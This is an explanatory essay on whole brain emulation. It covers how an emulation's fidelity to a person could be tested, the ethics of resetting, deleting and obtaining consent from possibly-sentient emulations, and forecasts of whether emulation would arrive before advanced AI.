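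An emulation should perform as the original person does, even on tests where that person does badly, so a dyslexic person's emulation should be dyslexic. Linssen and Koene also want evidence that each test gives consistent results and measures what it is supposed to. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient, and there is no agreement on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough.

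They define fidelity as the degree to which the emulation corresponds to the person, and expect its makers to aim for the highest fidelity their resources allow. The makers have to decide how many compartments each neuron needs, how precisely to store each number and how short to make each time step. Halving the time step typically doubles the computation. A time step that is too long can make neurons fire together artificially, which a network test would detect.

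In the invented example, suppose that halving the time step three times raises a copy's similarity from 0.70 to 0.76, then 0.78, then 0.781. The last halving doubles the cost for an improvement too small to distinguish from the person's daily variation, so most buyers would stop before it. Linssen and Koene expect some people to pay for subtle improvements anyway, and they worry that only the rich will be able to afford the best copies. Buyers may also disagree about what matters. A pianist, for example, might give up some skill at arithmetic to keep precise control of her fingers.

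Becoming an emulation might change someone's personality and goals, so Linssen and Koene suggest testing soon after the emulation starts, before it has had time to react to its new existence. Early testing makes sense for memory and knowledge, but it would be unfair for dexterity because the emulated person may still be learning to use an unfamiliar body.

### Friends and family as judges

In the ordinary Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Sebastian Seung has suggested a personalised version for uploads, in which friends and relatives try to tell the copy from the person they know. They would notice things that no standard test covers, such as how someone teases a brother or avoids an argument.

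Convincing a few relatives would not show that an emulation is faithful. If friends could identify the copy 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent, testers would need about 190 separate judgements for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. After a destructive scan, the original person could not take part, so judges would have to compare the copy's answers with old recordings or their own memories. Bereaved relatives may also judge too leniently.

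The more serious problem is that a system trained on someone's letters, messages and recordings, like the language model trained on a diary, might also pass. If an emulation's makers used the same material to adjust their model, its good performance may come from that material instead of the scan.

A test of private memories would help distinguish a faithful emulation from an imitation. Before dying, the person could answer 100 multiple-choice questions about private events they had never written about, then answer them again some months later. An independent custodian would keep the answers from the emulation's makers. Later, both the emulation and a language model trained on everything the person wrote would take the test. With four choices per question, guessing would match about 25 of the person's first answers. If the language model matched 40, the emulation 85 and the person 90 on the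 second attempt, the emulation would clearly have information that was missing from the writings. It should also repeat some of the person's mistakes. For example, if the person wrongly remembered a childhood car as blue, the emulation should remember it as blue too.

Even this would not prove that the copy works like a brain. If software could one day decode memories from a scan, a company might feed them to a language model that could then answer most of the questions correctly. Testers would have to inspect how the makers built the system, and disturb its internal activity to see whether its answers depend on that activity as a brain's would.

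### What a living person could contribute

The rules on human research described earlier limit the risks to volunteers more than the information volunteers can give. A consenting adult can lawfully provide years of test results, interviews, sealed accounts of their memories, and video of how they walk and speak. They can also have MRI scans and EEG recordings, and give blood for genetic analysis.

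Researchers can also run some perturbation experiments on volunteers. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil held against the scalp excites the cortex underneath with brief magnetic pulses, while an EEG records how the response spreads. Researchers screen volunteers first because the pulses carry a small risk of seizures. With medical supervision and a review board's approval, they can also measure how someone responds to a sedative or a stimulant, which would test parts of the model's chemistry. They can generally record single neurons only in patients who need electrodes for treatment, and even then only a few hundred neurons.

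Other people have rights over some of this material. Some American states, for example, require everyone on a telephone call to agree to a recording. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover dead people, although member states may have their own laws. American federal rules protect a patient's medical records for 50 years after death. Anyone planning to be emulated would be wise to state in writing who may use their data and for what.

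Testers need repeated sessions to measure how closely a person resembles themselves from day to day. Ten sessions on different days give 45 pairs to compare, but people improve with practice, so each session needs a fresh version of the tests. It is best to start while the person is well, because someone in the last weeks of a brain disease may resemble their earlier self less than a good copy would.

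These data would let testers reject many bad copies but would do less to confirm a good one, because an EEG electrode picks up the combined activity of a huge number of neurons, and many different models could produce the same signal.

| Success level | What data from life could test | What would remain untested |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Functional brain emulation | Whether patterns of sleep and waking resemble human EEG recordings | Whether the right cells produce those patterns |
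| 4. Species-generic emulation | Behaviour and learning, compared with those of many volunteers | Rare situations and slow changes that the tests did not cover |
| 5. Individual emulation | Whether skills, responses and sealed memories match this person better than others | The activity of nearly every single neuron, and memories that nobody asked about |
| 6a. Social role-fit emulation | Performance in a job, and whether friends accept the copy | Roles that the copy has not tried |
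| 6b. Mind emulation | Reports and brain responses that normally accompany consciousness | Whether the copy experiences anything |
| 6c. Personal identity emulation | Whether memories and character continue | Whether the person has survived |

More data would narrow the gaps at levels 3 to 6a, but not at the last two. Survival depends on the philosophical questions discussed earlier. Linssen and Koene list several functional tests for consciousness, including whether the subject understands scenes from a film. Researchers can also measure the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. This complexity is typically high when people are awake and low when they are in dreamless sleep. A faithful emulation would understand the film and show the same difference between waking and sleep, but if the biological theory of consciousness is correct, it could do both without feeling anything.

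## Whether the simulated subjects could themselves be harmed

If a good enough emulation of a person can suffer, a painful test on it still hurts somebody. This possibility matters for proposals to use emulations to avoid experimenting on people. Cryonics Archive's *Revival of Alcor Patients*, for example, argues that any method of reviving people from cryonic storage needs testing on human subjects first, and that basic ethical principles will therefore force researchers to rely heavily on simulations and emulations.

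### Virtual laboratory animals

Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, used to simulate neural networks. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that he switched off his office computer one evening, realised he was deleting a network, and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided the network was simpler than the metabolism of the bacteria under his shoes, but that a complex enough network might deserve some care.

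Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Experimenters should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. The principle leaves open whether emulated mice feel pain. Sandberg expects people to keep disagreeing about that, with no easy way to prove it either way, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry".

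The law does not currently follow this principle. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods. An emulated mouse is presumably not a living vertebrate. The American rules on human research protect living individuals, so they presumably would not cover the emulation of a dead donor either.

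Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers, or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. Virtual painkillers are attractive because a programmer could block one receptor in every neuron without causing the stomach upset that a real drug can. But the programmer would have to know which activity amounts to suffering, and that requires some of the understanding that Byrnes says researchers lack. A model without pain systems is also less faithful to the animal, and it can't be used to test pain treatments.

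Virtual animals would not replace real ones at first. According to Gizmodo's report on a talk by Sandberg, researchers will probably need to run tests on laboratory animals to make the simulations accurate.

Whether virtual animals would reduce suffering in the long run depends partly on how many there are. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an emulated mouse suffers as a real one does. Replacing 100 real mice with 100 emulated ones would then cut the expected suffering by 90 per cent. But extra copies need only computing time, and if a laboratory ran 10,000 of them, the expected suffering would be ten times that of the 100 real mice. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes a more general fear of a "suffering explosion" among artificial minds whose experiences nobody can reliably assess, and traces this fear to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger.

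### Why better tests need more protected subjects

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug relieves chronic pain without making people apathetic. A crude model of a few pain pathways can't suffer much, if at all, but it also can't be used to test for apathy. An emulation of a whole person could be, because it would reproduce the brain activity that makes the person miserable or stops them caring. Anyone who thinks this activity produces feelings therefore has a reason to protect the emulation.

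The dilemma is much less serious for some tests than for others. Few people would worry about the welfare of an emulated retina, and asking an emulated person about a childhood holiday is harmless in itself. It is more serious for tests of pain, fear, brain damage or long isolation, and for the faulty models that researchers would have to run before they had a good one.

Repairing a faulty model could cause the most harm. If the emulation in the earlier example with twenty missing mechanisms were a person, trying every combination would put more than a million branches through a minute each of possible confusion or distress, about two years in total.

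In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company starts with averages of their parameters and improves her by trial and error. Emma runs for the equivalent of several million years before her thinking even resembles a dream or a psychosis. The company then deceives her about where she is, erases her memory when she makes choices it dislikes, and deletes many copies of her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this probably wrongs her, including destruction, suffering, deception and confinement.

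They write about attempts to make AI systems safe, and they don't predict that a typical emulation would have Emma's life. Researchers who only wanted to check an emulation's fidelity would have no reason to brainwash it, but they would still have reasons to run faulty versions, hide the purpose of a test and restart it from a saved state.

### What a reset does to the subject

Some sedatives leave patients awake during a medical procedure but unable to remember it. If a patient screamed throughout, few people would say that forgetting made the procedure harmless. The same reasoning applies to an emulation that feels an hour of pain before its operators restore it to an earlier checkpoint. The reset prevents later distress, such as nightmares, but does not undo the pain the emulation already felt.

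If the operators repeat a painful one-hour trial a hundred times, each branch experiences it as the first. Nobody remembers a hundred hours of pain, but the simplest way of counting gives a hundred hours in total. One could reply that identical experiences should count only once. *Replication Ethics* (2017) examines how much ethical weight multiple emulations of one brain deserve, and connects this question to the value people place on diversity when they think about other species. Someone who values diversity may see little point in creating a hundredth copy, but it is harder to see why pain should matter less because someone else has felt the same pain.

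The reply would justify very few useful experiments anyway. Researchers learn nothing from an exact rerun unless they are checking the software, so the branches worth running are the ones that differ.

Deleting a branch raises a separate problem, even if the branch felt no pain. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some supporters of emulation, including Michael Cerullo and Keith Wiley, think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, which would make deleting it a death. Others, including Hayworth, think personal identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting branches may be acceptable as long as the memories persist. Deleting a branch an hour after the checkpoint would then be like losing an hour to amnesia.

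Hayworth's essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* discusses an operation in which surgeons cool a patient's brain, stopping all patterned activity between neurons for up to an hour. Doctors regard the person who wakes up as the same patient. This is good evidence that pausing an emulation and later resuming it need not be a death. It is weaker evidence about deletion, because the surgeons don't destroy the brain and start again from an earlier copy.

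The view that deleting a branch only causes amnesia becomes less convincing as the branch gets longer. A person might not mind losing the last hour, but would probably mind losing ten years in which they had married. The view also depends on the laboratory restarting the saved copy, since otherwise nobody wakes up with amnesia. Sandberg describes "partial deaths" that seem less bad than ordinary ones, which fits these cases better than calling every deletion a death or saying that none of them are.

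Aaronson considers whether it would be acceptable to "murder" an emulated person by deleting a file, and says this moral objection may be the most pressing one to his project. He answers that software can be backed up, whereas physics might make it impossible to back up a biological brain. If so, killing a person is irreversible, while deleting one of several copies of an emulation is not. Aaronson likes this answer because it doesn't require finding out whether emulations are conscious. Backups make deletion less serious, but they don't help a copy in pain, so whether emulations are conscious still matters when a test might hurt them.

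There is also a more radical argument that deletion is harmless, but it rests on a theory too speculative to justify any laboratory in deleting simulated people. *Law without law* (2017) presents a theory of physics that begins with an observer's states and the probabilities of what the observer will experience next. It concludes that starting a simulation doesn't bring an observer into existence and stopping it doesn't kill one, but leaves open whether torturing a simulated observer makes anyone more likely to suffer. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024), which develops a similar approach, warns against inferring that stopping a simulation is harmless just because the observer might continue in some other form.

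Saving every branch would make it unnecessary to choose between these views, but it would be expensive. A thousand finished branches would need four million terabytes, at the 4,000 terabytes per checkpoint given earlier. Bradley and Saad also ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed the backups. A laboratory that went bankrupt, for example, might be unable to keep paying for the storage of a thousand paused people.

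### Whether a donor can consent for the emulation

Someone who wants to be emulated might sign a form agreeing to painful tests on the emulation. If the emulation is the same person, the form is like any other advance consent to research, and the emulation still has the right to stop.

If the emulation is a new person, the donor has even less authority. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that an emulation cannot accept or reject its own creation beforehand. A parent can agree to some research on a child, but review boards limit the risk, and a donor should hardly have more authority over an adult mind than a parent has over a child. On both views, the donor can consent to the scan but cannot commit the emulation to the tests.

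A faithful emulation would probably agree to the tests at first, because it would remember signing the consent form and have the same reasons for doing so. A respondent in the survey by McKenzie and colleagues made a similar point about survival, saying that an accurate emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too. The researchers should therefore ask the emulation again once it knows what the tests are like.

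Resetting an emulation makes this kind of consent easy to abuse. Suppose an emulation has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to a test each time somebody asks, depending on its mood and the wording. If the operators reset it after every refusal and ask up to ten times, they have a 65 per cent chance of getting a yes. They could then truthfully report that the subject consented. A reasonable safeguard would be to record every refusal, including those erased by a reset, and show the record to the emulation before it decides.

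Changing the emulation so that it wants to be tested is no better. Bradley and Saad argue that the emulation could not have consented to this change, since the change came before the consent it produced. They add that consent should be informed, which is hard to achieve when the tests rely on deceiving the subject.

It is unclear whether a freely consenting emulation should be allowed to undergo a very painful or lethal experiment, knowing that its operators will delete it and restore a backup. Sandberg notes that current views on self-experimentation rule this out, holding that some things are never acceptable for science, though ideas about unacceptable risk have changed before. The backup weakens the usual objection to lethal experiments, at least on the amnesia view, but not the objection to torture.

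### Protecting someone whose body is a file

An emulated person would depend on the operators for almost everything. Sandberg observes that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change the emulation, or copy it without its knowledge. He suggests setting strict privacy rules and letting emulated people own the hardware they run on, since it is in effect their body.

Chomanski objects that the officials enforcing such rules would be as self-interested as the people they were supposed to control. He finds little solid evidence that review boards protect research subjects effectively, and notes that the US Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover laboratory rats and mice. He would instead have agencies compete to protect emulated people, who would pay them out of their own earnings and could switch agency if the service was poor. Outsiders could sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep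 part of the damages.

That may suit emulations with jobs, but a new emulation in a laboratory has no income and may have no way to contact an agency. Chomanski mentions in a footnote that if emulation preserves identity, people could hire their protectors before they are scanned. Donors could reasonably do this even if they expected the emulation to be a different person, much as parents leave money in trust for a child.

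### If the first human emulation is damaged

Sandberg warns that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whose makers would have a duty to look after them. Switching off such an emulation might be wrong, and he is uncertain whether it would be acceptable to store it while researchers tried to make a better one.

Pausing the emulation and storing it seems the most defensible choice if it is in distress and nobody can relieve it. A paused emulation feels nothing, and the decision is reversible. But a pause with no prospect of treatment could last forever, so the makers would need to schedule reviews of the case and set aside money for them. If the emulation is impaired but content, pausing it would serve its makers' convenience and take away a life it enjoys.

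Making a better emulation from the same scan might not help the first, damaged one. On the memory view, the second emulation is the same patient after treatment, without the memories of the failed run. On the view that each branch is a person, the second emulation is a new person, and the first patient remains untreated. Repairing the damaged emulation would be better on both views, if the repair kept its memories.

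*Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) recommends that the first person emulated should be of suitable age, with no brain injury or mental disorder. Faults in the emulation would then be easier to recognise, because the original person had none of the symptoms. The paper also asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stopped working on the project because it no longer saw value in it. If the emulation has a person's moral status, this would surely be wrong, just as it would be wrong to kill a person for leaving a research project.

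### What practitioners think about revival

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 biostasis practitioners whether an ideal emulation would be a genuine revival for them, or for someone they knew who had signed up for preservation. Thirteen mostly or fully expected a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and three leaned that way. One was unsure, one leaned towards no, and four mostly or fully expected that it would not be a revival.

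So 16 of the 22 at least leaned towards yes, but people who work on preserving brains are more likely than most to think so. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of people interested in cryonics, only about half of whom thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a survey of philosophers about teletransportation, an imaginary procedure that raises a similar problem of survival. About 40 per cent considered it death and 35 per cent survival.

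These answers matter less to the ethics of testing than they might seem to. A person can be certain that their emulation would be someone else and still think that it would feel pain. To consider testing harmless, they would have to believe that the emulation would feel nothing.

### The case for testing freely

According to the biological theory of consciousness described earlier, a computer that calculates what neurons do has no experiences, just as a simulated forest fire has no heat. Even if an emulation screamed and begged the experimenter to stop, it would not be suffering. If the theory is right, refusing to experiment on emulations would be a serious mistake, because patients would wait longer for treatments and researchers would go on hurting animals that certainly can feel.

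People who think an emulation would feel nothing can also explain why it would scream. A faithful emulation would report pain because it reproduces the processes that make people report pain, whether or not it felt any. Sandberg thinks that asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain would start to provide relevant evidence. It might, but both sides predict that the emulation would say yes and sound sincere.

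The weakness of the case for free testing is that it needs near certainty that Emma lacks interests like a human being's. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that she has them. Even at 1 per cent, the expected harm from 10,000 hours of painful tests would equal 100 hours of human pain. Defenders of free testing may reply that nobody can justify the 1 per cent, and that the same reasoning would protect many doubtful cases. Their complaint about the number is fair, but they would still need a good argument for a much smaller one.

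Doctors have been confidently wrong before about whether patients can feel pain. *The stakes of AI moral status* describes Jeffrey Lawson, a baby whom surgeons paralysed but did not anaesthetise before operating on his heart. His doctor told his mother that nobody had ever shown that babies feel pain. His case shows that a lack of proof that a being feels pain is weak evidence that it doesn't, though emulations, unlike babies, do not share our biology.

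Sandberg is agnostic about whether a being needs experience to matter morally. If having goals is enough, the makers of an unconscious emulation might still have some moral obligation to it. Even people who reject that idea should keep the donor's private memories confidential, since a laboratory that can run the emulation can also question it about the donor's friends.

### Which tests each view permits

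The views disagree most about what happens at the end of a test.

| Test | If emulations feel nothing | If they may feel, and deletion is like amnesia | If they may feel, and each branch is a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the scan, the code or an isolated piece of retina | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A painless memory test, followed by a reset | Permitted | Permitted with the emulation's consent | Permitted with consent if the operators save the finished branch and can resume it |
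| A painful trial, repeated from a checkpoint | Permitted | Only within the limits for a human volunteer, counting every repeat | The same limits, and the operators must save every branch |
| Disabling part of the brain to see what changes | Permitted | Permitted with consent if it is painless and the operators then resume the undamaged copy | Only if the operators can reverse the damage in the same branch |
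| Running a million faulty versions to find a repair | Permitted | Very hard to justify unless the versions are unconscious | Ruled out unless the versions are unconscious |

Researchers could do a good deal to limit possible harm without first settling which view is right. They could run many tests of neural responses on an emulation under simulated general anaesthesia, which should prevent experience if it works as it does in people. They could also keep branches short, since measuring an immediate effect like the one in the earlier example might take only 32 paired runs of a second each. Before starting any of these runs, they could ask the emulation's permission.

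## Whether emulation would arrive before or after advanced AI and other technologies

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom considered emulation easier to plan for than AI because it had a well-defined goal that researchers could apparently reach by extending existing technology, while nobody could clearly measure how far away AI was. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. A human emulation now looks unlikely to come first, though forecasts differ on how unlikely.

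### What has to be finished first

A human emulation needs a computer that can run it, a scan, rules for how the neurons behave, and evidence that the finished model is right. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that some of these get more support from outside the field than others. Computers improve regardless of interest in emulation because gamers and businesses buy them. Microscopy and image processing depend on research budgets. Hardly anyone outside the field needs to handle millions of blocks of brain tissue or infer the properties of neurons from images, so they expected progress there to need the most support and be the hardest to forecast.

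A lack of data now limits brain models more than a lack of computing power does. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Validation has to come last, and a failure can send researchers back to an earlier step. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo whose author used an AI model for many of the calculations, describes a hypothetical team that scans a human brain and then discovers it needed a molecular label it had not used. Because the brain cannot be scanned again, researchers will probably take at least one mouse, and plausibly many, through the whole process before scanning a person, according to the memo.

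### How the roadmap's dates have fared

The 2008 roadmap estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain in real time. Using the faster of two price trends, it put the date at 2019 for a network of spiking neurons, 2033 for a model with ion channels, and 2044 for one that also tracked metabolites.

The first date was much too early. The spiking network needs 10¹⁸ operations a second, by the roadmap's figures. An H100, a common AI processor, performs about 67 trillion a second on this kind of work and rents for about $2 an hour, according to the memo. The network would need about 15,000 H100s, which a million dollars would rent for about 33 hours.

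Machines of roughly this size exist. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion neurons by researchers at Fudan University in China. It used 14,000 processors and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan, and they gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. Computing power arrived later and cost more than the roadmap predicted, but it still arrived before the brain data needed for emulation.

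The roadmap also concluded that if models with ion channels were enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. Neither date has passed, but researchers have not yet finished emulating the worm, which the roadmap placed near the start of its sequence. A mouse emulation would have to follow unusually quickly to meet the earlier date.

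### Sandberg's model of arrival dates

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a probability. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. Sandberg's model generated 100,000 possible futures, each in the following way:

1. It picks the level of detail that an emulation needs, usually close to a model with ion channels, and works out the computing power this requires.
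2. It picks a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. Each tenfold range is equally likely.
3. It fits a curve to a random resample of historical computing prices. The curve eventually levels off, because of physical limits. The year in which the budget buys enough power is T_hardware.
4. It picks the year in which serious research on brain-scale scanning begins, at any time in the 30 years after 2014.
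5. It adds a scanning time, typically about ten years, and a separate time for the neuroscience, which varies much more.

Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

T_emulation = max(T_hardware, T_start + scanning time, T_start + neuroscience time)

Suppose research starts in 2030, scanning takes 12 years, neuroscience takes 35, and the hardware becomes affordable in 2050. The emulation then arrives in 2065, when the neuroscience is finished, and scanning the brain ten years sooner would not change that date.

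Scanning and neuroscience share a starting date, so they tend to be early or late together. Emulation needs all three technologies, and this shared timing makes it more likely that all of them will be ready by a given date. If each had an even chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three would be 12.5 per cent if they were independent, and 25 per cent if scanning and neuroscience always arrived together.

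In 20 per cent of the model's futures, computers never become powerful enough for emulation. Among the futures in which emulation does arrive, it arrives before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent, by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. The model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore about 40 per cent.

Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of computing prices. The median date moved only five years, to 2059, but the share of futures without enough computing power rose to 51 per cent. The most common cause of delay also changed, from hardware to neuroscience. With the newer prices, hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of the successful futures and neuroscience in 35 per cent. With the older prices, hardware arrived last in 32 per cent and neuroscience in 51 per cent.

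How much warning people would get depends on the last obstacle to emulation. If it is hardware, working emulations of smaller animals will show what is coming. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could come suddenly after a long period without apparent progress, and computers might by then be able to run a great many emulations at once.

Sandberg describes the model as mostly a combination of his own guesses and says that readers should be very skeptical of its predictions. It assumes that the neuroscience can be done at all, and it has no separate term for testing a finished emulation or for the legal and ethical limits on such tests. These simplifications make its dates too early. Leaving out any help from AI makes them too late.

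### What a mouse or human connectome would cost

The Simons Foundation (2021) reported that John Ngai, director of the US government's BRAIN Initiative, expected it would be at least five years before the technology was good enough to start mapping a whole mouse brain. In 2023, Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* recommended making the map a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Schons, the full report estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need about five years to collect the images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Correcting the software's mistakes by hand would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years.

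Wellcome estimated that this proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years, which implies a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing a way to avoid most of this work, says proofreading accounts for more than 95 per cent of the total cost. The figures it adapts from Wellcome give 86 to 95 per cent, but in either case a cheaper microscope would save little.

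AI has helped most with proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, learns what real neurons look like and rejects biologically implausible joins between fragments. Schons reports that it reduces proofreading about eightyfold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, proofreading would take 1,250 person-years instead of 100,000 and cost between $90 million and $260 million.

E11 Bio gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so that software can recognise separate fragments of the same cell. With these advances and expansion microscopy, Schons thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Nobody has yet mapped a complete mouse connectome. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by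 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

A human brain is far more difficult. Proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000, and at that price, proofreading the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $86 trillion. Schons calculates that the full cost per neuron must fall to about one cent for a human connectome to cost a billion dollars. If software takes over nearly all the proofreading but equipment prices stay the same, he expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions each.

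The memo gives a similar figure for electron microscopy, about 190,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy with present equipment would need about 900,000. Some light microscopes already collect images 56 times faster, but at a resolution too coarse for tracing neurons. The low estimate, about 16,000 microscope-years at a cost of around $4 billion, assumes that engineers can combine this speed with the resolution of the best expansion methods, which no existing instrument does.

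### Forecasts for a working emulation

A connectome is only part of an emulation. Schons expects that, with about $100 million, somebody could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. If that works, he suggests that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost a billion dollars and the first human emulation tens of billions.

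Neuroscientists as a group are less optimistic. In 2025, Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published a survey of 312 neuroscientists that included questions about when emulation would be achieved.

| Forecast | Worm or insect | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, with optimistic budgets | Within 3 to 8 years (insect or fish) | 2030s, or ten years later | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
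| Sandberg, median if emulation ever arrives | No estimate | No estimate | 2064 |
| Neuroscientists surveyed in 2025, median | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |

The forecasts do not all describe the same achievement. Schons describes a generic human brain, assembled from measurements of many people, and calls copying a particular person's memories and character a further step up "the speculation ladder". His forecast of the late 2040s is therefore the earliest plausible date for an intermediate step toward emulating a particular person.

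The biostasis practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues also compared ways of reviving people preserved with today's methods. They thought emulation was the most likely to be developed first, and that repair by molecular machines was nearly as likely as emulation to be technically feasible. Most expected reversible preservation of a whole mammal, in which the animal itself wakes up with its memories, to be decades away. Practitioners have reason to hope that some form of revival will work, but their optimism should affect their comparisons between methods less than their estimates of whether any method will work.

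### When AI might arrive

Forecasters usually ask when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, but they differ on its exact definition and the likely date. OpenAI has set itself a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

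The slower AI forecasts are closer to the emulation dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median AGI date of 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for people with a record of accurate forecasting. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and they use a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

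Sandberg's model roughly suggests that if AGI arrives in 2032, the chance that emulation comes first is well under 2.4 per cent. If AGI arrives in 2050, the chance is a little under 25 per cent, and lower still after allowing for the possibility that emulation never arrives. Emulation comes first only if AI develops slowly and emulation develops quickly, and a general obstacle such as a shortage of computing power would delay both.

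The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, and so sees little overlap with the dates forecast for emulation. That seems likely to be right, but the slow forecasts for AI and the optimistic ones for emulation could both be true.

### Why AI is easier to develop by trial and error

AI developers work with software from the start. They can copy a model, change one thing, and run the same test on both versions the same day. If the change makes the model worse, they go back to the saved copy. Emulation researchers gain this advantage only once they have a working model, and until then most of their experiments involve tissue. Even with a working model, they can't reset the animal it has to match.

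This explanation for why AI is ahead is an inference, although Schons comes close to it when he writes that brain emulation "is fundamentally not a digital process". The memo gives two months as an optimistic time in which to scan, model and test a mouse and then correct the method. At that pace, a team would complete 60 cycles in ten years, while an AI team running 100 one-day experiments at once would complete 365,000.

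AI developers' advantage in repeating experiments is somewhat smaller than it seems, because training one of the largest models takes months and a huge data centre. They can test ideas on smaller models first, but emulation researchers can also learn from flies before they try mice. AI developers still have an advantage because a small AI model costs very little to copy, while a fly brain has to be scanned.

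A supporter of emulation might reply that speed matters less because copying a brain doesn't require knowing how intelligence works, but this argument is weaker than it was in 2008. At that time, it seemed that AI researchers might have to work out the principles of thought first. They have since made most of their progress without much theory, by training larger networks on more data and keeping what worked.

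Emulation probably needs more theory than the reply assumes. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves wrote that it could not succeed without some functional understanding, because researchers must know which data matter and how to test the result. They added that money can quickly buy more microscopes or computers if those are the bottleneck, but helps less when nobody understands the neuroscience. The difficulty Byrnes raised about repairing a failed model is an example of this lack of understanding.

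### How much AI could speed up neuroscience

Advanced AI would also help develop emulation, so emulation might follow soon after. AI could trace neurons, choose experiments, write simulation code and look for mechanisms missing from a model, but it could not make neurons mature faster.

Suppose that emulation would take 30 years without AI, and that 12 of those years are biological waiting that nobody can shorten. If AI makes the remaining 18 years of work ten times faster, the total is

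12 + 18/10 = 13.8 years

Speeding up most of the work tenfold makes the whole project only 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 12 years. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Schons gives no numbers, but he similarly doubts that AI's gains in some steps will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

The answer depends mainly on the 12-year wait, which is an invented figure. If the wait consisted of 24 six-month experiments done one after another, an AI that chose better experiments might need only half as many, which would cut the wait to six years and the total to 7.8 years. Running experiments side by side would also help, except where one depends on the result of another.

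The memo gives a much shorter estimate of the unavoidable wait. It assumes that a superintelligent AI and about $10 billion for equipment are already available, and divides the remaining work into stages that mostly have to be done in order.

| Stage | Time | Why it cannot go faster |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how each type of neuron responds and changes | 3 to 12 months | Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature, and researchers need at least two batches |
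| Testing the method on mice | 2 to 4 months | Each correction requires another scan |
| Scanning a person | 2 to 4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks even with unlimited equipment |

The stages add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as a very optimistic estimate and more than a year as a more realistic one, since a careful team might also want to test monkeys.

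The greatest uncertainty is how the brain changes with experience. Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but much less about how its synapses change over hours and days. To learn this, they could grow neurons, stimulate them in a known way, and then destroy them to measure what had changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many are necessary. Researchers could instead simulate the molecules in a synapse. With current methods, this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, but each simulation shows every intermediate stage, and AI might make the software far more efficient.

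The memo's schedule is probably too short for a good emulation of a particular person. Two to four months of testing on mice cannot show whether an emulated mouse still learns and remembers normally after a year. The memo warns that slightly wrong rules might change a person as long-term drug use does, leaving them recognisable but with an altered personality, and such faults take time to appear. The schedule also relies on the claim that most differences between people are in their wiring, not in the rules. The crabs with different ion channels are a reason to doubt that claim, though the memo says researchers could repeat some measurements for each person if necessary.

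### Whether emulations would still matter

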